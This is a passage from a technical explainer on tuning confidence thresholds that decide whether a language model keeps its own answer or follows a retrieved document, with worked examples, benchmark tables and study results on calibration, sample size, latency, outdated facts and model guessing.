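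The rule for marking answers can matter as much as the threshold. In *BalanceRAG*, Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026) marked Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers in several ways. When an answer counted as right if its meaning was close enough to the reference, retrieval cut the error rate from 20.2% to 14.8%. When another language model judged the answers, retrieval raised the error rate from 12.8% to 26.9%. A threshold tuned with the first rule would therefore favour the documents more than one tuned with the second. A sample of the marked answers is worth checking by hand before tuning.

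### What tuning gained on six question sets

Huang and colleagues tuned the InternalConf threshold separately for each of their question sets, using 100 labelled questions for most sets, 75 for FreshQA and 50 for RedditQA. Half the documents were wrong, as they were for the test questions. The table shows situated faithfulness in percent. The "rescaled" column comes from a related method, explained below.

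| Question set | Llama-3-8B, threshold 0.5 | Llama-3-8B, tuned | Llama-3-8B, rescaled | GPT-4o mini, threshold 0.5 | GPT-4o mini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.8 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| RedditQA | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.5 |
| NaturalQA | 51.3 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PopQA | 58.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| FreshQA | 46.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
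| ClashEval | 44.7 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 42.6 | 48.3 |
| Average | 58.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

Tuning raised the average by 1.9 points for Llama-3-8B, 0.9 for GPT-4o mini, and 1.3 for GPT-4o (from 74.3 to 75.6). FreshQA and PopQA account for three quarters of Llama-3-8B's improvement. For both GPT models, all of the improvement came from ClashEval, and the average of the other five sets fell slightly.

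Wherever tuning changed Llama-3-8B's results, accuracy rose with right documents and fell with wrong ones, so the tuned threshold was above the default of 0.5. On PopQA, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% with right documents and fell from 42% to 35% with wrong ones. Llama-3-8B had been overconfident, and at the default threshold it kept too many of its own wrong answers.

Tuning the threshold lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on NaturalQA. Across the same 300 questions, the tuned threshold gained 3 correct answers when the documents were right and lost 14 when they were wrong. This higher threshold had presumably done better on the 100 questions used for tuning, but it did not do better on these 300.

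Tuning also can't make up for a score that ranks answers badly. It raised ContextConf, which applies a threshold to confidence in the context answer, only from 50.0 to 51.2 for Llama-3-8B and from 53.2 to 53.7 for GPT-4o mini.

### Rescaling the scores instead

Another option is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and adjust the scores so that a score of 0.5 means the model is right half the time. Huang and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which sorts the labelled answers by score and finds the best-fitting accuracy curve that never falls as the score rises. Whenever a lower-scoring group of answers is more accurate than the next group up, the method merges the two groups and assigns them their average accuracy.

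Suppose there are six labelled answers:

| Score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Rescaled score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer at 0.5 is out of order because the answers at 0.6 and 0.7 are wrong, so the method merges the three into a group with an accuracy of one third. A threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled scores then keeps the answers that originally scored 0.8 and 0.9.

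Tuning the original threshold gives the same result. If each question comes with one right and one wrong document, and the model reads both correctly, a threshold of 0.7 gives 8 correct final answers out of 12. Thresholds below 0.7, or of 0.8 and above, give at most 7.

When context answers are right half the time, an internal answer is worth keeping if the model is right more than half the time at that confidence score. Isotonic regression followed by a cut at 0.5 finds that boundary, and so does a search for the most accurate threshold, which is why the rescaled and tuned results are identical on RedditQA, PopQA and FreshQA. On the other three sets, the two methods chose different thresholds from the same labelled questions. Rescaling did 2.1 points worse on TriviaQA and 3.2 points better on ClashEval. The choices probably differed because some thresholds were almost equally accurate, so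 small differences in procedure could change which one was chosen.

Better calibration did not by itself improve the answers. On TriviaQA, rescaling reduced Llama-3-8B's expected calibration error from 13.6% to 6.8%, but situated faithfulness fell. Rescaling is still useful in practice because it makes the threshold easy to adjust. If the documents improve until context answers are right 80% of the time, the threshold can be moved from 0.5 to 0.8 without searching for a new value.

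### Why small samples mislead

Suppose that 20 of 100 labelled questions have scores between two candidate thresholds, 0.5 and 0.7. On questions like these, the model's internal answers are right 55% of the time and its context answers 50%. The lower threshold is better because it keeps the internal answers, and its expected advantage on the 20 questions is 20 × 0.05 = 1 correct answer. But the number of correct internal answers in a sample of 20 has a standard deviation of

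√(20 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 2.2

The noise is more than twice the better threshold's advantage. Even if context answers are right on exactly half the questions, the better threshold will look worse in about 25% of samples and tie in another 16%. If the number of correct context answers also varies by chance, the standard deviation rises to about 3.2.

Even in the less noisy case, about 400 questions would have to fall between the two thresholds for the expected advantage to reach two standard deviations. That would take around 2,000 labelled questions in all. Labelling that many is rarely worthwhile, because choosing the wrong threshold here lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Large differences are much easier to detect. If the internal answers were right 75% of the time, the expected advantage would be 5 questions, and the better threshold would look worse in fewer than 1% of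 samples.

The best-scoring threshold's accuracy is also overestimated, because it scored best partly by luck. Dong and colleagues compared accuracy on the questions used to choose the threshold with accuracy on new ones. With 120 labelled questions, their single-threshold rules scored 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points lower on the new questions, depending on the model and data. With 960, the difference was less than a point. Rules with two thresholds usually overfitted slightly more and were no more accurate on new questions.

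The number of labeled questions a task needs therefore depends on how much there is to gain from using confidence. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, retrieval often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Rules chosen from 60 labeled questions beat the best policy that ignored confidence by about 5 points there, nearly as much as rules chosen from 960. Where the passages almost always helped, rules chosen from 60 questions did 0.9 to 1.8 points worse than the best policy that ignored confidence.

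*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that even fewer labelled examples can be enough for a different task. It used Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, to detect misbehaviour by AI systems, and ten labelled examples per benchmark gave most of the benefit of a fitted threshold. That is enough to correct a threshold that is far off, but not to fine-tune one that is nearly right. Most of the benefit came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked cases very well (AUROC 0.963) but a threshold of 0.5 missed too much of the misbehaviour. On sixteen others, the gain was small and could have been zero.

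### When the documents in use are better than the test documents

Benchmarks often contain many wrong documents because researchers want to study conflicts. A threshold tuned on such a benchmark makes the model keep its own answer too often in a system whose documents are mostly right.

In Task A, the calibrated example from earlier, the best threshold was 0.5 when half the context answers were right. If 95% of them are right in use, that threshold gives 825 correct answers out of 1,000, while following every document gives 950. Conversely, a designer who expects 95% would set the threshold so high that the model always follows the document. If the documents then deteriorate until only half the context answers are right, the system gets 500 correct answers when it could get 690.

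The same reversal appears in Huang and colleagues' results when the shares of right and wrong documents change. With tuned thresholds, GPT-4o mini averaged 83.8% with right documents and 51.7% with wrong ones. Plain document prompting averaged 93.3% and 10.1%.

| Share of wrong documents | Tuned InternalConf | Plain document prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 89.2% |

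A rule that was 16 points better on the benchmark would be 7 points worse in use because it was tuned to the wrong target. For each candidate rule, the designer should weight accuracy with right documents and accuracy with wrong ones by the shares of each expected in use. A search over the same stored answers with those weights would have chosen higher thresholds.

Documents taken from the real search system have the right mixture of correct and wrong ones, but the wrong ones may be too rare to learn from. If 5% are wrong, 200 questions would include only about 10 wrong documents. One solution is to estimate the share of wrong documents from those 200 questions, add more wrong documents to the calibration set, and reweight the examples to match the estimated share. The estimate will still be rough, since 10 wrong documents in 200 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 9%. Checking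 how the chosen threshold performs across that range is safer than relying on a single figure.

Reweighting corrects only the proportions. It still assumes that the added documents resemble the wrong ones the system will retrieve, and that they accompany similar questions. Subtly outdated pages may mislead a model when an invented claim would not, and they may be concentrated on subjects where the model's own answers are also unreliable.

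### Cheaper ways to choose a threshold

A designer can set a threshold without labelled answers by using a percentile of the model's uncertainty. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) describes this method for deciding when to retrieve. The designer records the model's uncertainty on a sample of questions and sets the threshold so that the system retrieves for a chosen share, such as the least certain 30%. This keeps the number of searches close to a budget but doesn't take accuracy into account.

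A percentile cut fails when the model knows almost nothing about the task. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions written from the documents themselves. Even among the tenth of its unaided answers with the highest confidence, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 24% of the time, while retrieval was right on 73% to 85% of questions. A percentile cut that kept this top tenth would replace mostly right answers with mostly wrong ones. A faulty prompt template affected some of the unaided answers, but under every scoring method the researchers used, retrieval alone reached at least 92% of the accuracy possible by always picking the better source for each question. A threshold search on labelled examples would find the right policy here if it included the option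 of following every document.

Sharing one threshold among several tasks makes better use of scarce labels. Four tasks with 50 labelled questions each provide 200 for setting a common threshold, which reduces the noise but introduces an error if the tasks differ. There is some evidence that sharing can work. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) reports that 0.9 was the best threshold for declining to answer for every method it tested, based on a search using 100 questions from each data set. Wang and colleagues found that a threshold set on Natural Questions often came within a few points of the best accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA.

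Tasks can share a threshold if they use the same document source and the model is overconfident to a similar degree on each. Comparing the model's average confidence with its closed-book accuracy on each task is a quick check of overconfidence. By this check, GPT-4o was overconfident on ClashEval's questions about names and underconfident on those about sports records, so the two sets should not share a threshold.

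A designer can also use the accuracy of the context answers alone as the threshold. Marking 200 of these answers estimates their accuracy to within about 6 points if 80% are right. This threshold works if the confidence scores are calibrated, but raw scores rarely are. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether a switch is worth building, because a switch can add very little if 95% of the context answers are already right.

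*How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) sets the threshold for a retrieval gate from the model's errors instead. The gate retrieves for enough low-confidence questions to cover 90% of the errors in a labelled sample. The designer needs to mark only the internal answers, but the rule ignores whether the documents would correct those errors. On task A, the questions with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 contain 330 of the model's 370 errors, or 89%, so a strict 90% target would require retrieval for every question. If half the context answers are right, that gives 500 correct answers instead of 690.

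### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Dong and colleagues tested how reliably they could choose a policy using 400 labelled questions. They picked the fastest policy whose accuracy on those questions was within one percentage point of the best fixed policy, which reads the same number of passages every time. In the hardest case, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, the chosen policy missed that tolerance on the remaining questions in 56% of 200 random draws. Adding a safety margin for sampling error cut this to 10%. The margin was designed for a 5% risk in a single comparison, but they tested many thresholds on the same questions, and each one was another chance to pass by luck.

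Learn-Then-Test is a statistical framework that corrects for this. It treats every candidate threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026). The designer chooses a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds it.

Suppose the maximum acceptable error rate and the maximum acceptable chance of wrongly accepting a threshold are both 10%, and a candidate threshold produces 8 errors in 100 calibration answers. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 100 would contain 8 or fewer errors 32% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to accept the threshold. With 5 errors, that probability is 5.8%, and the threshold passes. An observed error rate of 8% also passes if it comes from 1,000 answers, because the probability is then about 2%.

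Testing 20 thresholds requires a stricter standard than testing one. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so each threshold must pass at 0.5% instead of 10%. Another option is to fix the order of the tests in advance, run each at the full 10%, and stop at the first failure.

Jia and colleagues apply this approach to a system with two thresholds. The system gives the model's internal answer if the model is certain enough. Otherwise, it retrieves and gives the new answer if the model is certain enough of that, or declines to answer if not. Their method tests pairs of thresholds and, when a pair passes, transfers its share of the acceptable risk to slightly more permissive pairs. It then selects the passing pair that lets the system answer the most questions.

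On TriviaQA, with Llama-3.1-8B and a maximum error rate of 11%, the two-threshold system gave an average of 2,288 correct answers on about 3,200 test questions, and 9.9% of its answers were wrong. Always retrieving, with one threshold for declining, gave 2,036 correct answers under the same limit, and never retrieving gave 1,780. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, where retrieval reduced errors much more, always retrieving did slightly better than the two-threshold system.

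The guarantee covers the error rate among the answers the system gives. A plain switch has to answer every question, so it may have no threshold that meets the target. The experiments also used many labeled calibration questions, about 3,200 for TriviaQA and 900 for Natural Questions. The guarantee holds only while new questions, documents and answers resemble those in the calibration set.

### When to set the threshold again

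A small change to the prompt can change the scores a lot. Wang and colleagues set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, and the system retrieved documents for 45.2% of questions and answered 51.6% correctly. When they told the model to think step by step, the system retrieved documents for 75.8% of questions at the same threshold, and accuracy fell to 42.2%. Adjusting the threshold to lower the retrieval rate again raised accuracy to 49.4%. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, generating answers with some randomness hardly changed the retrieval rate.

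The retrieval rates are more reliable evidence than the accuracy figures. In the study's main results on Natural Questions, the gate scored 3.8 points higher than never retrieving, though it retrieved for only 0.8% of questions. Retrieving for 0.8% of questions can raise accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

A new model usually needs a new threshold too. In *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), which uses uncertainty to decide whether a model should reason at length, the best threshold was 32 for three small models and 39 for a larger one.

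A new document source affects only the context answers, so the designer can reuse the internal answers and their scores when resetting the threshold. A new model or prompt requires new answers and scores, but the questions and reference answers remain valid. Between checks, a system can track the share of questions whose confidence scores fall below the threshold. A sudden change in that share means the questions or the scores have shifted. Because the confidence score is calculated without the documents, the share won't change if the documents get worse, so someone still has to mark a sample of context answers from time to time.

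## Testing whether the switch is worth having

Even a carefully tuned switch can perform worse than no switch, so a designer has to compare it with simpler policies on questions that weren't used for tuning.

### Four comparisons

The simplest policies to compare with the switch are always following the document and never following it. A random mixture follows the document on the same share of questions as the switch, but picks those questions by chance. A perfect chooser answers correctly whenever either the document or the model's own knowledge gives the right answer. It needs the reference answers, so nobody can build it, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any switch.

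Task B, the earlier example where the model is overconfident, shows why one comparison isn't enough. Suppose context answers are right 80% of the time and the threshold is 0.5, so the switch follows the document on 300 of the 1,000 questions.

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never follow the document | 420 |
| Random mixture, following on 300 questions | 534 |
| Switch with a threshold of 0.5 | 600 |
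| Always follow the document | 800 |
| Perfect chooser, if the two sources' errors are unrelated | 884 |

The switch gives 66 more correct answers than the random mixture, so the confidence scores carry information. Following the document raises accuracy by 60 points on the 300 questions where the switch follows it, compared with 38 points on average across all 1,000 questions. The lead over the mixture is the share of questions followed multiplied by the difference between these two gains, or 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.38) = 0.066. But always following the document gives 200 more correct answers than the switch.

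A random mixture of the two fixed policies can't be more accurate than the better one. It is a useful baseline when a system can run only a limited number of searches, because it shows whether the scores help to pick the right questions. Without such a limit, a switch has to beat the better fixed policy. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the gate's F1 was 0.024 higher than with random selection of the same number of questions, but only 0.016 higher than with constant retrieval.

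A gate can look better than it is if it isn't compared with both fixed policies, always retrieving and never retrieving. Wang and colleagues report that their gate matched or beat always retrieving while cutting retrieval by 70% to 90%. But in their tests of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, never retrieving was also more accurate than always retrieving, by 1.4 to 13.2 percentage points. In the main results for their preferred score, the gate beat never retrieving by 0.8 to 3.8 points. As noted earlier, retrieval can't explain all of the study's gains.

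### Rescue and harm

The rescue rate, mentioned earlier, is the share of all questions on which only the context answer is right, and the harm rate is the share on which only the internal answer is right. A perfect chooser fails only when both answers are wrong, so its accuracy is:

perfect chooser = always following + harm rate = never following + rescue rate

A perfect switch can therefore improve on always following the document by at most the harm rate. Dong and colleagues prove that its lead over the better fixed policy is the smaller of the two rates.

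They measured both rates on TriviaQA, using five passages per question from the prepared pools or the Wikipedia index described earlier. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Model and documents | Never follow | Always follow | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prepared pools | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 87.8 |
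| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 77.4 |

With the pools, even a perfect switch could add only 3.7 points to Qwen3-8B's accuracy. With Wikipedia, it could add 13.2, because the passages led the model to answer wrongly about a quarter of the questions it would have got right without them. For Qwen3-32B, always ignoring the Wikipedia passages worked better than always following them, so a switch could improve on that policy by at most the rescue rate of 9.2 points.

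Benchmarks built around conflicts leave much more room for improvement. On TriviaQA in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where half the documents are wrong, a switch that always chose correctly would beat GPT-4o mini with plain document prompting by roughly 35 points. A large gain there is weak evidence that the switch would help much in a search system with a harm rate of 4%.

The same limit applies to decisions about reading more. In Chhikara's tests, each additional batch of passages corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time. Perfectly choosing when to read the next batch could therefore beat always reading it by only 3.6 points on average. In all six combinations of model and question set, reading all three batches beat both the raw and the calibrated confidence rules by at least 10.6 points in right answers. Part of that gap arose because the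 confidence rules could decline to answer. The batches were also designed to include the supporting passages, which a real search might miss.

The designer can estimate both rates from a labelled sample and use the same sample to compare a finished switch with a fixed policy. Only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, only the switch is right on 12 and only the fixed policy is right on 5. The switch leads by 3.5 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time.

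### Confidence against the best simple policy

Dong and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons. They used seven settings of about 2,000 questions each, combining TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO with the two Qwen3 models and the two kinds of document source. For each question, a policy could give the model zero, one or five passages. The adaptive policies set that number based on the probability of the model's closed-book answer.

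The researchers compared each adaptive policy with the best simple policy under the same cap on the average number of passages per question. A simple policy used either a fixed number of passages or a random mix of two fixed numbers. The researchers scored every policy with the five-part procedure described earlier and averaged the results over twenty splits.

The table shows the adaptive policy's lead in percentage points. The last column compares policies that take the same time, including the time for the closed-book answer.

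| Setting | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Lead at a cap of 0.5 passages | Lead at a cap of 2 passages | Lead at a cap of 2, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 33.7 | 3.7 | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 44.3 | 2.1 | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 18.9 | 2.8 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7 | 13.2 | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
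| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9 | 8.4 | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2 | 15.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3 | 12.5 | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

At a cap of an average of half a passage per question, the adaptive policy won in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With the pools, the best simple policy used one passage for a random half of the questions, while the adaptive policy used one for the half on which the model was least confident. This kind of gain comes from giving scarce documents to the questions that need them most, so it can occur even if documents never do any harm.

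With a cap of one passage or more, every question could have a document, and the adaptive policy's advantage shrank to at most 1.1 points in the pools. When the simple policies could also read two or three passages for every question, the adaptive policy fell behind by 1.3 points on TriviaQA at a cap of two and by 2.1 points on Natural Questions at a cap of three. A system that always reads five passages is therefore a weak baseline.

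Substantial gains at these higher caps appeared only with Wikipedia, where harm was common. The largest was 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 6.7. Letting the simple policy read two or three passages didn't reduce that gain.

A high harm rate didn't guarantee a gain. With Wikipedia and a cap of two passages, Qwen3-8B captured 30% of the possible improvement on TriviaQA but only 4% on Natural Questions, where its lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Five passages raised its average accuracy on Natural Questions from 23.7% to 32.3%. Skipping them therefore usually lowered accuracy, and the confidence scores had to be good enough to make up for that loss.

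Low confidence helped to predict whether adding a first passage would rescue or harm an answer, but it hardly helped to choose between one passage and five. This explains why adding a second threshold for that choice brought no significant improvement in any of the seven settings.

The larger model's gain on Natural Questions is less secure than it looks in the table. The main scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the reference, and Qwen3-32B wrote longer answers when it had passages. Its lead at a cap of two fell from 3.5 points to 0.6 with exact matching and to 0.4 with F1. Qwen3-8B's lead on TriviaQA with Wikipedia was about 5 points under all three measures.

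### The time for the extra answer

A confidence rule has to generate a closed-book answer before it can decide. Dong and colleagues estimate that this takes 107 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Searching Wikipedia and answering from one passage takes 132 milliseconds, and using five passages takes 201 milliseconds. The closed-book answer takes almost as long as the one-passage answer because most of the time is spent generating tokens, at about 27 milliseconds each, rather than reading the prompt.

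A gate saves time only if it skips enough questions to pay for all the closed-book answers:

share of questions skipped > time for the closed-book answer / time to search and read

The gate must skip more than 107 / 201, or 53%, of the questions when there are five passages, and more than 81% when there is one. In the pools, at a cap of two passages, the adaptive policy skipped only 19% of TriviaQA questions and none of the others, so the computation for the closed-book answers was almost entirely extra.

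Counting this time removed all the gains in the pools, including those at half a passage per question. On TriviaQA, a lead of 7.5 points became a deficit of 6.1. The adaptive policy stayed ahead in three Wikipedia settings, where it skipped 60% to 86% of questions at a cap of two. The timings come from one graphics processor handling one question at a time. A system that processes questions in batches could have a lower break-even point.

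Wang and colleagues save time by measuring uncertainty on a draft of only 20 tokens. This helps when answers are long. Their answers on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions took about 2 to 10 seconds without retrieval. It would not help with Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers, which took 107 milliseconds and so can be only about four tokens long.

### From a gate to a switch

The policies in this study are gates, but a gate and a switch with the same threshold, prompts and documents give the same final answers, so several of the findings apply to switches too. The limit set by the harm rate applies exactly, as does the finding that confidence can identify some of the questions where a document would do harm. The gains with Wikipedia at higher caps are a reasonable guide to what a switch might achieve in a similar system, although the policies could also vary the number of passages.

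The gains at an average of half a passage per question do not carry over to a switch, because they come from limiting searches, and a switch is used when the document is already available. The results on reading one passage or five also do not apply, unless the switch can choose between context answers based on different numbers of passages.

The time calculation is less favourable to a switch. If the switch always generates both answers, one after the other, Qwen3-8B needs about 308 milliseconds with five Wikipedia passages instead of 201. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A switch that stops after a confident internal answer can avoid reading the document, but it saves no search time if the search has already run. Excluding the 18-millisecond search, answering from one passage takes about 114 milliseconds, so the switch would have to stop early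 on about 94% of questions to save any time. In most cases, a switch is worth having only if it improves the answers.

Having both answers provides information that a gate lacks. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested ways to predict how much retrieval improves an answer, using Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B on three question sets. One method compares the model's uncertainty in the two finished answers. Its correlation with the improvement ranged from −0.04 to 0.56, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of answer quality. A separate model that read the question, the passages and both answers reached 0.45 to 0.89, but Dado and colleagues had trained it on 24,000 questions for each combination. They also report that using retrieval selectively gave better answers than using it every time.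 A designer with enough training data can therefore learn much more from the content of the two answers than from their confidence scores.

### A setting with almost nothing to gain

Lee and colleagues tested two uses of confidence, and both failed the success criteria they had fixed before running the experiments. They tested four open-weight models on questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from passages in scientific and encyclopedic documents. Their confidence score was the length-normalised probability of the model's unaided answer.

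One use of confidence was to select questions for further training. The method combined low confidence with two other signals. To pass, it had to improve the model more than training on the same number of randomly selected questions did. It failed for all four models in the registered runs. In a later test on Gemma-2-9B, removing confidence from the selection rule changed the result from a fail to a pass. These results concern training rather than the choice of a source, but they show why a comparison with random selection is useful.

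The other use was a rule that chose the model's answer, chose the retrieved one, or declined to answer. The researchers first measured how much any such rule could gain on 2,860 questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Never retrieve | Random choice | Always retrieve | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
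| Gemma-2-9B | 8.1 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 69.9 | 73.5 | 74.0 |

Depending on the model, there were only 5 to 14 questions where the model's own answer was right and the retrieved answer was wrong, a harm rate of 0.2% to 0.5%. Even with the threshold chosen after the results were known, no confidence rule did better than retrieving every time.

The rule specified in advance did much worse. With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B got 68.4% right on the scientific documents when it had to answer every question, compared with 80.6% for always retrieving. On the encyclopedic documents, it got 74.6%, compared with 81.4%. The rule compared percentile ranks, with a penalty on the model's own score, so it had the weakness of percentile comparison described earlier. Some internal answers still ranked high enough to be chosen, although very few were right.

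Even when it could decline to answer, the rule did worse than always retrieving on the scientific documents. It answered 80.9% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right, while always retrieving answered every question and was more accurate. The rule met two of its four criteria, including higher accuracy on the questions it answered than on those it declined. It failed to beat its own components or to offer a better trade-off between errors and questions answered. Repeating the test without the faulty prompt template mentioned earlier gave the same result on all four criteria.

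These failures don't show that the confidence scores were useless. Their AUROC was 0.65 to 0.81, which overlaps with the range for internal answers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where a switch did help. The difference is that retrieval almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one here. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much a perfect chooser would improve on the best single source before building a rule. They also caution that their questions favour retrieval, because each was written from a passage in the collection.

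A switch may not help even when retrieval is poor. On questions where the search didn't return the right passage in its top four results, always retrieving was only about 22% accurate, but the model's own answers were right even less often.

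## When a confident model is wrong

A rule for choosing between the model's own answer and the retrieved document can do well on average but still fail on particular kinds of question. Keeping confident wrong answers lowers accuracy when the document is correct, and discarding right answers lowers accuracy when the document is wrong.

### Facts that changed after training

If a company has had the same chief executive for ten years, thousands of pages in a model's training data name that person, and the model gives the name with high confidence. When the company appoints someone else, the answer becomes wrong but the confidence stays the same, because the model has not changed. The system then keeps the old name and rejects a retrieved document that gives the new one.

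A good threshold can become a bad one as facts change. Suppose answers with a confidence score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time while the facts hold, and the retrieved documents are right 80% of the time. If a share s of the questions at that score concern facts that have since changed, the model's accuracy at that score falls to 0.9 × (1 − s). Once s exceeds about 11%, following the document is the better choice, even though the model, the prompt and the scores haven't changed.

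The reference answers in a calibration set also go out of date. If they are as old as the model's training data, a test of the switch will count the model's outdated answer as correct and will not reveal the error. Designers should therefore update the reference answers before reusing a calibration set.

FreshQA, the time-sensitive set in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, gives only indirect evidence of the problem because it mixes fast-changing facts with static ones and the published results don't separate them. With correct documents and a threshold of 0.5, InternalConf lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.7% with plain document prompting to 83.7%, and Llama-3-8B's from 91.3% to 69.3%.

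Dividing the loss by the share of internal answers that were wrong gives the minimum share of those wrong answers that the switch kept. For GPT-4o mini on FreshQA, the loss was 12.7 points and 47% of internal answers were wrong, so the switch kept at least 27% of the wrong ones. The minimum was 12% on NaturalQA, 32% on PopQA, 35% on TriviaQA and 71% on RedditQA. The switch therefore didn't keep wrong answers unusually often on time-sensitive questions as a group, though it may have done so on those where the facts had changed.

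ClashEval's news questions test a related problem because they cover events that happened after the models were trained. Wu and colleagues wrote them from Associated Press stories published in March 2024, and each has a numerical answer. The three models whose token probabilities were available all did badly without the article, but their confidence differed widely.

| Model | Accuracy without a page | Average probability | Accuracy with a correct page |
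|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.47 | 97.1% |
| Llama-3 | 7.1% | 0.61 | 91.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 0.23 | 90.8% |

Llama-3's average confidence was 0.61, so at least 22% of its answers must have scored above 0.5. Only 7.1% of its answers were right, so a switch that keeps the model's answer above that threshold would keep a wrong one on at least 14% of the questions. GPT-3.5 was about as inaccurate but much less confident. Changed facts are probably harder for a switch than new events, because the model has already learned a definite answer and doesn't have to make up a number.

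The remedy has to use information other than the confidence score. A system can follow the document whenever the answer to a question is likely to change, or compare the document's date with the model's training cutoff. But following the document means losing protection against false ones. Raising the confidence threshold involves the same tradeoff to a lesser degree. When Huang and colleagues tuned the threshold for Llama-3-8B on FreshQA, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.0% with true contexts and fell from 23.7% to 18.0% with false ones.

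### Models that guess

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can decline or guess. A system can use the retrieved document whenever the model declines, but it will replace a guess only if the model's confidence falls below the threshold. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, blames guessing on benchmarks that reward models for attempting every question because they don't penalise wrong answers.

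The firm's own benchmark of factual questions, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

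A high rate doesn't mean a model knows little, because the formula leaves out the questions it answers correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in factual accuracy. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, more than half of those it didn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%.

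How often a model guesses matters when a designer moves a threshold from one model to another. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 400, or 16 questions, and the other on 59%, or 236. If a third of the wrong guesses score above the threshold, the switch keeps about 5 wrong answers from the first model and 79 from the second. If every retrieved document is right, these wrong answers lower accuracy by about half a point for the first model and 8 points for the second. A designer who tunes the threshold on the first model sees few wrong guesses and so has little reason to raise it.

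A new version from the same company can behave just as differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, though accuracy rose only modestly. The firm changed the question set in October 2026, so these figures aren't comparable with the later ones. The effort setting may also matter. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis lists 4% for the same model at medium effort. The higher figure is probably for high effort.

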